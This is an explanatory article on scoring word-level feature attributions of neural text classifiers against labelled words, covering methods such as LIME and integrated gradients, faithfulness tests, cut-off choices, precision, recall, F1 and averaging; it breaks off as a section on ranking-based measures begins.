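# Scoring word-level explanations of text classifiers with kappa, precision and recall

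## Text classifiers, word attributions and labelled words

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews, or toxic and harmless comments. Many classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can read the reasons for a decision off a network's parameters. A common remedy is feature attribution, which gives every word of a text a number meant to express how much the word mattered to the decision. Software can then highlight the high-scoring words for a reader. The many attribution methods often give different answers, so researchers need a way to tell which are good. One way is to compare the words that a method ranks highest with words that someone has labelled in advance as important. Three statistics can express the match: precision (the share of the top-ranked words that are labelled), recall (the share of the labelled words that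 are top-ranked) and Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond what chance would produce).

### One review and its scores

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, describe the usual set-up. The classifier turns each word into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the word, and uses the embeddings to compute a probability for every class. It predicts the most probable class, and that class's probability is the classifier's confidence.

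*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) gives the example of a plainly negative film review that a neural network classified as positive. The review begins "steve martin is one of the funniest men alive" and says that anyone who agrees will share the reviewer's disappointment with the film. The reviewer writes that Martin "can be hilarious" and has given cinema some of its best laughs, but "you won't find any of them here". An attribution method found that "funniest" and "hilarious" were important for the positive classification, and it ranked "disappointment" among the strongest words against it. The scores suggest that the network counted praise of the actor as evidence of a positive review.

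Attributions can also expose a fault in a classifier that has high test accuracy. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. Their attribution method highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%.

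### Nine attribution methods

Write f(x) for the classifier's confidence in the class it predicted for the text x.

**Leave-one-out** deletes a single word and measures the drop:

score of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

If deleting "hilarious" lowered a classifier's confidence in "positive" from 0.80 to 0.65, the word would score 0.15. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied a version of this method to film-review sentences, using the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct class. Some words, such as "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", had negative scores because the classifier did better without them. The method requires running the classifier again for every word. It can also miss redundant evidence, since deleting one of four words of praise in a review may change very little.

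**LIME**, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, deletes many words at once. It produces thousands of variants of the text with random subsets of words missing, records the classifier's output on each, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words remain. The fitted weights w are the scores. They minimise

Σ s(z) · (f(z) − w·z′)²

where z is a variant, z′ is a row of ones and zeros for the words present and absent, and s(z) is larger for variants closer to the original text. A cap on the number of words with non-zero weights keeps the explanation short.

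The **gradient** method deletes nothing. A neural network's output is a differentiable function of the embeddings, so one backward pass through the network yields, for each word, the rate at which f changes as its embedding changes. This gradient is itself a vector, and its length or the mean of its components serves as the word's score. **Gradient times input** takes the dot product of the gradient with the embedding:

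score of word i = ∇ᵢf · vᵢ

Wallace and colleagues derive this from a first-order Taylor expansion, which makes it a cheap approximation to removing the word.

Both gradient methods break down where the network's response has flattened out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit for an output that it alone produced. Their own method, **integrated gradients**, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline b (for text, often embeddings of all zeros) to the actual input v:

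score of word i = (vᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢf(b + α(v − b)) dα

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average slope, ½, by the distance, 2, gives x the correct score of 1. The scores of all the words always sum to the difference between the outputs on the text and the baseline.

**DeepLIFT** (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*) also measures from a reference input. Instead of gradients, it uses ratios of finite differences, which it multiplies back through the network in a single pass. Each ratio is the change in a unit's output from its reference value divided by the change in its input. The contributions also sum to the total change in output, and x again gets a score of 1 in the one-variable example. Sundararajan and colleagues object that such ratios do not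 in general obey the chain rule, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different attributions.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) distributes the output score backwards through the network. It divides each neuron's share among the neurons in the layer below, roughly in proportion to what they contributed, until the whole score is assigned to the input words. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) brought LRP to text classification. Shrikumar and colleagues note that, leaving aside adjustments for numerical stability, the original LRP rules give the same scores as gradient times input up to a scaling factor. Agreement between the two methods is therefore weak confirmation of either.

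**Grad-CAM** is specific to convolutional networks, which slide filters over short windows of neighbouring words. It weights the outputs of the last convolutional layer by the gradients of the predicted class, then scales the resulting map to the length of the input. The map is coarse because each filter output covers several words.

Some classifiers learn **attention weights** for the positions in a text and use them to combine those positions into the summary on which they base their decision. These weights can be read directly as word scores. However, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) point out in *ERASER* that the weights usually apply to representations that already contain information from the surrounding words. A large weight at "film" might therefore reflect "disappointment" nearby.

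The choice among these methods matters. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four of them to the same sentence and classifier. The word "eastwood" got the highest score in the sentence from the length of the gradient, the lowest from both gradient times input and LIME, and a middling one from integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the classifier reacts to actors' names could not have told from these scores whether it does.

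### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation can be judged by its plausibility or its faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often conflate the two. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, or how well it matches what they consider good reasons. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the classifier relied on. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness in slightly more testable terms, as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input.

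The Steve Martin review shows how a person's reasons for a class can differ from the network's. A person who had to justify the class "negative" would probably pick out "disappointment" and "you won't find any of them here". This selection is a rationale, meaning the words or passages that a person (or a language model asked to explain itself) gives as the reason for a class. The network called the review positive, very likely because of "funniest" and "hilarious", although these words are poor reasons for a verdict on this film. An attribution method that highlighted the person's words as the grounds for the network's decision would look sensible to any reader, but it would be wrong.

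Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because an implausible one would at least make the judge wary.

### Word-deletion tests

Nobody can observe directly which words a network relied on, so tests of faithfulness work through proxies. For years the usual proxy was deletion: remove the words that the method ranks highest and see what happens to the classifier. DeYoung and colleagues turned this into two measures for ERASER, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales. For a set R of selected words,

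comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

A good selection has high comprehensiveness, since the classifier's confidence falls without the selected words, and low sufficiency, since those words alone give nearly the original confidence. Suppose the network is 0.80 confident that the Steve Martin review is positive, 0.35 confident without "funniest" and "hilarious", and 0.78 confident given only those two words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.45 and sufficiency 0.02, both good. To avoid relying on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words. Both measures remain in use, for instance in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026).

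Other deletion tests measure how far accuracy falls over a whole test set, or how many words must be deleted before the prediction changes. Nguyen counted deleted words for a neural network that classifies film reviews. Changing the prediction required deleting 68% of the text when words were removed in random order, but between 6 and 7% when they were ranked by leave-one-out, the gradient method or LIME with 5,000 samples. Deletion tests therefore do distinguish real attributions from random ones.

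Comprehensiveness and agreement with human rationales can favour different attribution methods. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that attention weights ranked the human-labelled words higher than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, with random scores at 0.259), but LIME's words were more comprehensive (0.187 against 0.129). LIME scored higher than attention on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets, while attention scored higher on agreement with the human labels in five.

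Deletion tests address the classifier itself, but one reason to look for an alternative is that their results are ambiguous. Confidence may fall because the important words are gone, or because the network wasn't trained on sentences with words missing. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could think of no empirical test that distinguished between a bad attribution method, a misbehaving model and an artefact of the altered input, so they argued from axioms instead.

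Confidence is also an unreliable measure. Wallace and colleagues point to evidence that neural networks are generally overconfident and can be highly confident about meaningless snippets of text. The results of deletion tests also depend heavily on the classifier's initial confidence. In Nguyen's film-review experiment, the rank correlation between confidence and the share of words that had to be deleted to flip the prediction was between 0.81 and 0.93 for every method except random deletion. A comparison of two classifiers or two sets of texts may therefore mostly reflect a difference in confidence.

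Leave-one-out defines a word's importance as the drop in the classifier's confidence when that word is deleted, so a test that measures the same drop is bound to favour leave-one-out.

Finally, the deletion measures can conflict. If "brilliant" and "superb" would each be enough to secure a positive prediction for a review, an explanation that selects only "brilliant" has near-perfect sufficiency but almost no comprehensiveness, because "superb" remains when "brilliant" is deleted. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, largely because the available proxies rest on different assumptions.

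### Comparison with labelled words

Comparing attributions with labelled words seems to avoid these problems, because it doesn't require deleting words or checking the classifier's confidence. The attribution method scores every word, and words whose scores pass a cut-off are marked. Comparing the marked words with the labelled words gives four counts: words both marked and labelled, only marked, only labelled, and neither. A statistic such as precision, recall or kappa summarises these counts in one number.

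Suppose a method marks "funniest", "hilarious" and "best" in the Steve Martin review, and a person has labelled "disappointment" and "won't" as the signs of a negative review. No word is both marked and labelled, so precision and recall are zero and kappa is slightly below zero, even if the method has identified exactly the words that misled the network.

What a score means depends on what the labels record. Labels can come from people, an algorithm, or texts built so that the decisive words are known. In an early comparison, Ribeiro and colleagues used labels that described the classifier itself. They trained models simple enough that anyone could look up which words they used, at most ten per review. LIME recovered more than 90% of these words on average.

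In *IDC*, a benchmark that generates its labels by algorithm, Khaleel, Qi and colleagues (2022) compare attributions with "interpretation features", words that "influence the domain expert in assigning a class label to a text document". Their examples for a positive film review are "fantastic", "magical" and "extraordinary". They wanted a measure that relies on neither classification accuracy nor prediction confidence. Their definition doesn't involve the classifier, so an expert's reasons for calling a review positive stay the same whichever network a developer trains on it, even if the network gets the review wrong. Agreement with such labels is evidence of plausibility. It is evidence of faithfulness only if we assume that the classifier and the expert respond to the same words, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human labels to test faithfulness.

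## Turning attribution scores into a set of marked words

Precision, recall and kappa compare yes-or-no marks, but an attribution method gives each word a real number. To convert these numbers into marks, a researcher has to decide how to define a word's score and how high it must be for the word to be marked. Studies make these choices differently, and the choices can change which method ranks first.

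### From a gradient to one number

The gradient methods need an extra step at the start. BERT, a pretrained language model on which many text classifiers build, reads a text as tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks). The standard version represents each token by an embedding of 768 numbers, so the gradient for a token also has 768 components. Call them u₁ to u_d, and the embedding v. The usual ways of reducing the gradient to one score are:

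mean = (u₁ + … + u_d) / d

L1 norm = |u₁| + … + |u_d|

L2 norm = √(u₁² + … + u_d²)

dot product = u₁v₁ + … + u_dv_d

The mean and the L2 norm of the gradient can rank tokens in opposite orders. Suppose token A has the gradient (0.6, −0.5, 0.1) and token B has (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). B has the higher mean (0.10 against 0.07), but A has the higher L2 norm (0.79 against 0.17). If A's embedding is (−1, 1, 0), the dot product of its gradient and embedding is −1.1, which looks like strong evidence against the class.

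The norms measure how sensitive the output is to changes in the embedding, whatever their direction. The mean is harder to justify, because it is proportional to the effect of raising every component of the embedding by the same small amount, a change with no particular linguistic meaning, and because large gradient components of opposite sign cancel.

Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, measured how the choice of reduction affects agreement with human labels. Their classifiers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They measured agreement by mean average precision, which is higher when the labelled words are nearer the top of the ranking. For gradient times input, they reduced the 768 products uᵢvᵢ either by the mean, which gives the same ranking as the dot product, or by the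 L2 norm. The mean scored 0.395 and the L2 norm 0.651. LIME scored 0.407 and occlusion, a relative of leave-one-out, scored 0.547, so gradient times input was worse than both with the mean and better than both with the L2 norm. The plain gradient scored 0.653 with either reduction, because the software had already taken absolute values and so positive and negative values could not cancel.

A norm isn't always better than a plain sum. Brinner and Zarrieß (2023), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, compared the two on film reviews. For the gradient, the norm agreed better with human labels (0.392 against 0.340), but for integrated gradients the sum agreed slightly better (0.381 against 0.369) and had nearly twice the comprehensiveness (0.528 against 0.274).

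### Joining the pieces of a word

BERT splits rarer words into pieces, so "bonehead" might become "bone" and "head", but people label whole words. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, adds up the scores of a word's pieces and divides the sum by a scaling factor. *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the highest piece score instead.

If the two pieces of "bonehead" score 0.5 and −0.4, the word scores 0.1 by the sum and 0.5 by the maximum. An unsplit word scoring 0.3 would rank above it by the sum but below it by the maximum. Unscaled sums also favour words with many pieces, so a word with three pieces at 0.2 each ranks above a single-token word at 0.4.

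Another solution is to keep the scores for word pieces and extend each word's label to all its pieces. *ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022), a software toolkit for comparing attribution methods, does this. A method that misses a three-piece word then gets three misses, and two classifiers that split words differently are no longer scored on the same test. Scoring whole words avoids these problems.

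LIME and leave-one-out can avoid the problem by deleting whole words. Brinner and Zarrieß's method, which learns how much of each word to mask, similarly uses one parameter for all of a word's pieces. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found that, for speech, perturbing whole words gave much more reliable scores than perturbing smaller units and combining the results. I expect the same for text, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

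### Negative scores

Many methods give negative scores to words that count against the class. Attanasio and colleagues report LIME's scores for the class "positive" on the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!". The second "great" gets −0.24, "nap" 0.17 and the exclamation mark 0.06. If two tokens are to be marked, ranking by signed score selects "nap" and the exclamation mark, while ranking by absolute value selects the second "great" and "nap". If a person has labelled both occurrences of "great" as the reasons for "positive", the absolute ranking gets a hit for the second "great", even though its negative score means it counted against that class.

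Signed scores are therefore appropriate when the labels record the reasons for one class, and absolute values when they record every word with an influence. The toolkit marks only tokens with positive scores. Integrated gradients gave all seven tokens in the same sentence negative scores, so this rule would mark none of them and precision would be undefined (0/0).

Signs also depend on which class the scores explain. A classifier with two classes often has a single output, for "positive", and a word that supports "negative" then gets a negative score. Bastings and colleagues reversed some rankings so that positive scores always meant support for the prediction. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) instead computed scores for the correct class, even where the classifier had chosen another. On the Steve Martin review, computing leave-one-out scores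 for "negative" instead of "positive" would reverse every sign, moving "disappointment" from near the bottom of the ranking to near the top. Agreement with a human rationale would rise, but the scores would no longer explain the network's decision.

### Punctuation and special tokens

BERT also adds tokens at the start and end of a text. Nobody labels these, so each one among the top-ranked tokens uses up a mark that can't be a hit. The same is usually true of punctuation. In the "great nap" example, removing the exclamation mark from the signed ranking promotes "for", which is little better.

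On a set of scientific abstracts, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, set the score of the last token in each sentence to zero because the human rationales in that set never crossed a sentence boundary. Agreement generally rose slightly. They made the same adjustment for every method, so the comparison was fair, but the adjustment used knowledge of how people had labelled the texts. Zero is also unsafe when scores can be negative, since it ranks above every negative score. Leaving such tokens out of the count is cleaner, as long as the labels leave them out too.

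### Where to cut the ranking

The simplest way to mark words is to use a fixed threshold, such as marking every word that scores above 0.1. This lets the number of marked words vary with the text, but the result depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten keeps the ranking the same but can change which words are marked. Text length also matters. If a text's scores are non-negative and sum to at most 1, no more than nine words can exceed 0.1, whether the text has 20 words or 500. Zaman and Belinkov chose a threshold of 0.167 because it gave the best match with human labels on one dataset, and there is little reason to expect it to suit another method.

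Marking the top k words removes the dependence on scale. However, it can mark one of two words with nearly equal scores and leave out the other, or mark words whose scores are negligible. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, list earlier studies that set k to 1, 2, 5, 6, 10 or 11. In their own comparison of six methods, agreement with human labels generally rose with k.

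One proposal is to choose k, the number of marked words, separately for each text and method. A word is marked if its score is higher than both neighbours' scores and the text's average. With a fixed k, LIME, a related deletion method and the plain gradient led on most measures of agreement. They lost that lead under the new rule, which mainly helped integrated gradients and gradient times input. The rule can't mark every word of a phrase, because two adjacent words can't each score higher than the other. It can mark at most three of the five words in "won't find any of them". *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) adds that such rules had not explicitly allowed for negative scores.

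Marking a fixed share of the words, such as the top 10%, adjusts for the length of the text but not for how much of it people label. DeYoung and colleagues note that rationale lengths differ considerably between their datasets. They can also differ within one dataset. In a collection of film reviews, the original annotators labelled 7.2% of the words on average, while the fuller rationales that DeYoung and colleagues collected for its test reviews cover 31.4%.

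Finally, a researcher can average the score over many cuts. In their self-training study, Brinner and Zarrieß mark the top 5% to 95% of tokens in steps of 5 percentage points and average the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, over the 19 results. Mean average precision scores the whole ranking without a cut. It is convenient for comparing rankings, but it doesn't produce the set of marked words required to calculate kappa.

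### Limits on precision and recall

Suppose a text has L labelled words and the method marks k words, of which h are labelled. Precision is h/k and recall is h/L. Since h can exceed neither L nor k,

precision ≤ L/k and recall ≤ k/L

and neither can exceed 1.

If a text has L = 4 labelled words and the k = 10 top-ranked words are marked, a perfect ranking puts the four labelled words first, followed by six unlabelled ones. Recall is 1, but precision is only 0.4. No method could do better at this k, although the precision alone might suggest that the method mostly picks the wrong words. With k = 2, the same ranking has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5.

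Dividing precision by recall gives L/k. For a given text and cut, this ratio is the same for every method that finds at least one labelled word. "High recall but low precision" then means only that k was larger than L.

Short texts also put a lower limit on precision and recall. In a 12-word sentence with 4 labelled words, only 8 are unlabelled, so any 10 marked words include at least 2 labelled ones. Even the worst possible ranking therefore gets a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.5.

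Setting k to the average number of labelled words, as Attanasio and colleagues do, only partly solves the problem. In the sentence pairs that Kamp and colleagues used, people highlighted 4 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 3. If one text has 1 labelled word, another has 7, and k is 4 for both, a perfect ranking gets a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1 on the first text, and a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.57 on the second. Its mean precision is then 0.63 and its mean recall is 0.79.

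Averaging over cuts lowers the ceiling as well. If people label a share π of the words (the prevalence) and the method marks a share q (the marking rate), a perfect ranking has an F1 score of

2 · min(π, q) / (π + q)

At the film reviews' prevalence of 31.4%, the average of this expression over the 19 cuts is about 0.68. Brinner and Zarrieß report 0.514 for a model trained on human rationales and 0.326 for random scores. The trained model's result is more than half of the way from random to the perfect result of 0.68, although it looks mediocre on a scale that ends at 1.

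### As many marks as labels

Both limits equal 1 when k = L. Precision and recall are then equal, and a perfect ranking scores 1 on every text, however many words people have labelled. Brinner and Zarrieß report this version alongside the average over 19 cuts, as a better guide to absolute quality. On the film reviews, the model trained on human rationales rises to 0.626, while random scores get 0.312, almost exactly the prevalence. The change also reverses the close ranking of their earlier masking method and Shapley value sampling, which averages a word's effect over many orders of adding words to the text. The masking method scores higher on the average over 19 cuts (0.404 to 0.390) but slightly lower with k = L (0.423 to 0.426).

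The drawback of setting k = L is that it gives the method information it would not have in use. A developer inspecting an unfamiliar classifier doesn't know how many words matter, and wants the highlights partly to find out. Under this setting, a method whose scores drop sharply after the last important word does no better than one whose scores decline smoothly, if both rank the words the same way.

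Bastings and colleagues planted one or two words in the training texts to determine the class, and they also set k to the number planted. To show how the methods would serve a developer who didn't know that number, they report how far down the ranking one must go to find all the planted words. For one recurrent network trained on Wikipedia comments, the L2 norm and the mean of the gradient had similar precision on planted pairs (0.56 and 0.60), but finding both words meant going through 13 tokens on average with the norm and 21 with the mean.

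### How configuration reorders the methods

The same experiment shows how much the earlier choices matter even when the cut is ideal. The table gives results for BERT with one planted word, so k = 1 and precision is the share of texts in which that word ranked first. The datasets are short film-review sentences (SST2), full-length film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments. A logit is the classifier's output before it is converted to a probability.

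| Method and configuration | SST2 | IMDB | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L1 or L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gradient, mean, logit | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline, logit | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients, mask-token baseline, logit | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients, mask-token baseline, probability | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients, padding-token baseline, logit | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

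On IMDB, integrated gradients scores 0.99 and the plain gradient 0.41 when gradients are reduced by the mean and the baseline is the mask token. With the L2 norm and a baseline of zeros, the plain gradient scores 0.99 and integrated gradients 0.59. The best baseline also varies with the data. The padding token, which normally fills up short inputs, did best on SST2 and worst on IMDB. These gaps are large, though small ones would mean little because each figure comes from a single training run.

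The choice between logit and probability made little difference to the plain gradient, and the chain rule explains why. If the probability is p = σ(f), where f is the logit and σ is the S-shaped function that maps it to a number between 0 and 1, then

∇p = p(1 − p) · ∇f

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every word in the text, so it cannot change their ranking. Integrated gradients adds up gradients from many points between the baseline and the text, and the factor differs from point to point. Points where the classifier is undecided get more weight than points where it is nearly certain, which can change the ranking. Using 1,000 points was rarely better than using 100.

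LIME's precision also varied with its own settings. On IMDB reviews with a planted pair whose order determined the class, its precision for BERT rose from 0.44 with 100 variants of each text to 0.70 with 1,000. On the comments with such pairs, replacing words with the token for unknown words gave a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.58 for deleting them.

No configuration is best for every network. For the recurrent network on Wikipedia comments, the mean of the gradient found a single planted word more often than the L2 norm did (0.59 against 0.37). But for BERT, the mean did badly throughout. Bastings and colleagues use this to explain why another group, which had also used the mean, found single planted words in SST2 with an accuracy of only 12 to 13%.

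## Precision and recall over important words

Once the marks are fixed, scoring a text comes down to counting. Take an invented review of 20 words: "The acting is wooden, the jokes feel stale, and by the second hour this dull sequel had become completely tedious." Suppose that "wooden", "stale", "dull" and "tedious" are the labelled words, and that an attribution method marks "tedious", "stale", "sequel", "wooden" and "hour" as the grounds for the verdict "negative". Each word belongs in one of four cells:

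| | Labelled | Not labelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 3 true positives | 2 false positives | 5 |
| Not marked | 1 false negative | 14 true negatives | 15 |
| Total | 4 | 16 | 20 |

The true positives, or hits, are "tedious", "stale" and "wooden". The method marked "sequel" and "hour" although they have no label, so they are false positives. It missed "dull", which is a false negative. Writing TP, FP and FN for the first three counts,

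precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 3/5 = 0.60

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 3/4 = 0.75

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 6/9 = 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. A method that marked only "tedious" would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25. Their ordinary mean is 0.63, but F1 is 0.40.

None of the three scores uses the true negatives. Accuracy includes them because it is the share of all words on which marks and labels agree, here 17/20 = 0.85. But a method that marked no words would still score 0.80, and it would score 0.93 on film reviews in which people labelled 7.2% of the words.

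Wrong highlights and missing highlights mislead readers in different ways. If "sequel" is wrongly highlighted, a reader may conclude that the classifier counts being a sequel against a film, and try to fix a fault that doesn't exist. A reader who sees no highlight on "dull" may conclude that the word made no difference. Developers hunting for a spurious cue can usually discard a few irrelevant highlights, but they won't find a cue that the method never highlights, so recall matters more to them. Precision may matter more to a moderator who must justify removing a comment, since one absurd highlight can discredit the whole explanation.

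The F-beta score allows for such preferences:

Fβ = (1 + β²) / (1/precision + β²/recall)

With β = 1 this is F1. With β = 2, recall gets more weight, and the example scores 0.71.

If the labels record a person's reasons, as in the Steve Martin example, a false positive such as "sequel" may still be a word the classifier relied on.

### What random marking scores

Suppose someone marks k of a text's N words at random, and L of the N words are labelled. Each marked word has a chance of L/N of being labelled, so the expected number of hits is kL/N. Dividing this by k gives the expected precision, and dividing it by L gives the expected recall:

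expected precision = L/N = π (the prevalence)

expected recall = k/N = q (the marking rate)

In the example, marking words at random would get one hit on average, for a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.25. The method got three hits, so its precision and recall are both three times the chance level. In a 20-word text with 12 labelled words, a precision of 0.60 would be no better than chance.

van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, derive such baselines for many classification scores. They note that the number of hits follows the hypergeometric distribution, the distribution for draws without replacement. For the example, it gives a probability of 3.2% for three or more hits and 25% for two or more. A single short text is therefore weak evidence about a method, even when its scores look good.

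Random marking has an expected F1 of

2πq / (π + q)

which is 0.22 in the example. This grows with the marking rate, so a method can raise its F1 simply by marking more words. At a prevalence of 0.20, random marking scores 0.13 if it marks a tenth of the words and 0.29 if it marks half of them. An F1 of 0.30 would be a clear success for a method with the lower marking rate and close to chance for one with the higher rate.

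Someone who knows nothing about the text does best by marking every word, which gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), or 0.33 in the example. This score can rival those of trained systems. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, people labelled about 7% of the text, so marking every word would score about 0.13. DeYoung and colleagues report a token F1 of 0.134 on BoolQ for a two-stage BERT model they trained to select the evidence.

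van de Bijl and colleagues regard their baseline as a minimal requirement, and for word highlights it is a very weak one. People rarely label words such as "the" and "by". The example has eight of these, and random marking among the other 12 words would have an expected precision of 4/12 = 0.33 and an expected recall of 5/12 = 0.42. An attribution method could therefore beat uniform random marking merely by avoiding function words, without reflecting anything about the classifier's decision. Cohen's kappa builds a correction for chance into the score itself, but it too assumes marking that is uniformly random.

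### Averages over texts

A test set contains many texts, and there are two common ways of combining their scores. Suppose text A has one labelled word, and the method marks that word and no other. Text B has ten labelled words and ten marked words, with two hits. Precision is 1.0 on A and 0.2 on B, so the per-document average is 0.60. Pooling the counts first gives

(1 + 2) / (1 + 10) = 0.27

Recall has the same values, since each text has as many marks as labels.

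Pooled precision is an average of the texts' precisions, weighted by the number of marked words in each text, so B has ten times the weight of A here. Pooled recall weights each text's recall by its number of labelled words. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) recommends these weights because precision is a proportion of predictions and recall is a proportion of actual positives. F1 has no such natural unit because its denominator adds marked and labelled words together.

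That advice suits someone who wants to know how far to trust a highlighted word drawn from the whole collection. But people read explanations one text at a time, so weighting every text equally seems reasonable for measuring the quality of a typical explanation. However, a text with a single labelled word has a recall of either 0 or 1, which adds a lot of noise to the average.

The choice of average can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second method also marks one word in A and ten in B, but misses the labelled word in A and gets five hits in B. Its per-document precision is 0.25, compared with 0.60 for the first method, while its pooled precision is 0.45, compared with 0.27. If long and short texts differ this much, a study should report both averages.

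Mean F1 can also be computed in two ways. One is to compute F1 for each text and take the mean, and the other is to compute F1 from the mean precision and mean recall. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that both formulas are called "macro F1" when the averages are over classes rather than texts. They show that the two formulas can give scores that differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently.

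The same algebra applies to averages over texts. Suppose a method marks only one of the ten labelled words in text C (precision 1, recall 0.1), and marks ten words in text D, including the only labelled one (precision 0.1, recall 1). F1 is 0.18 on each text, so the mean F1 is also 0.18. But mean precision and mean recall are both 0.55, and computing F1 from these means gives 0.55. This second formula in effect multiplies C's perfect precision by D's perfect recall, although neither text has a good set of highlights. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) also finds it harder to interpret because of such cross-products. For highlights, the mean of the per-text F1 scores is safer.

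Papers often leave these details unstated. Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, complain that papers and software packages compute F-measures in incompatible ways without discussing it. Two published F1 scores for highlights may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the attribution methods.

### Texts without labelled or marked words

Recall is undefined when a text has no labelled words, just as precision is undefined when a method marks no words. For example, a comment can be toxic as a whole even if an annotator can't point to any one toxic word.

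Van de Bijl and colleagues treat F1 as undefined if either precision or recall is. But F1 can also be calculated directly from the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives. It is then 0 if the method marks no words or if no words are important, and undefined only if both are true. Some evaluations set F1 to 1 when both are true, on the grounds that the method was right to mark nothing.

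Suppose 10 of 100 texts have no labelled words and a method's mean F1 on the other 90 is 0.60. Leaving out the ten texts keeps the mean at 0.60. If they are included, a method that marks five words in every text scores 0 on each of the ten, and its mean falls to 0.54. If the method marks nothing in those ten and gets a score of 1 for each, its mean rises to 0.64.

Leaving out texts where the attribution method marks no words is riskier than leaving out texts without labelled words, because the method then determines which texts are scored. A method with a strict threshold might get a high mean precision by marking words only in the easiest half of the texts. Comparing all methods on the same texts avoids this, and the number of omitted texts should be reported with the score. Pooling the counts over all texts also mostly avoids the problem, because marks in a text without labelled words count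 as false positives, and labelled words in a text without marks count as false negatives.

### Confidence intervals

A score from a limited number of texts needs a confidence interval, which bootstrap resampling can provide for any of these measures. The method draws n texts at random with replacement from a test set of n texts, computes the score on this sample, and repeats both steps a few thousand times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the resulting scores.

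The sampling unit is the whole text, because words from the same text aren't independent. For example, if the classifier relied on an actor's name in one review, the explanation method's marks in that review are likely to all be wrong.

Suppose 100 texts have ten marked words each, and precision is 0.9 in half of the texts and 0.3 in the other half. The overall precision is 0.60. Treating the 1,000 marked words as independent gives a standard error of √(0.6 · 0.4 / 1000) = 0.015 and an interval from 0.57 to 0.63. But precision has a standard deviation of 0.3 across texts, so the standard error over 100 texts is 0.03 and the interval runs from 0.54 to 0.66. Resampling words instead of texts would therefore understate the standard error by half.

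To compare two attribution methods, the researcher should score both on each resampled set and record the difference. Some texts are hard for every method, and taking the difference largely cancels this variation. The methods' separate confidence intervals may overlap even when one method is slightly better on nearly every text.

The interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of texts. Training the same classifier again might produce different attributions, and estimating that variation requires training several classifiers.

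### Measures that use the ranking

Several related measures use more of the ranking than a single cutoff does, or use the scores that produce it. For the invented review, suppose the method ranks "tedious" first, "stale" second, "sequel" third, "wooden" fourth, "hour" fifth and "dull" ninth.

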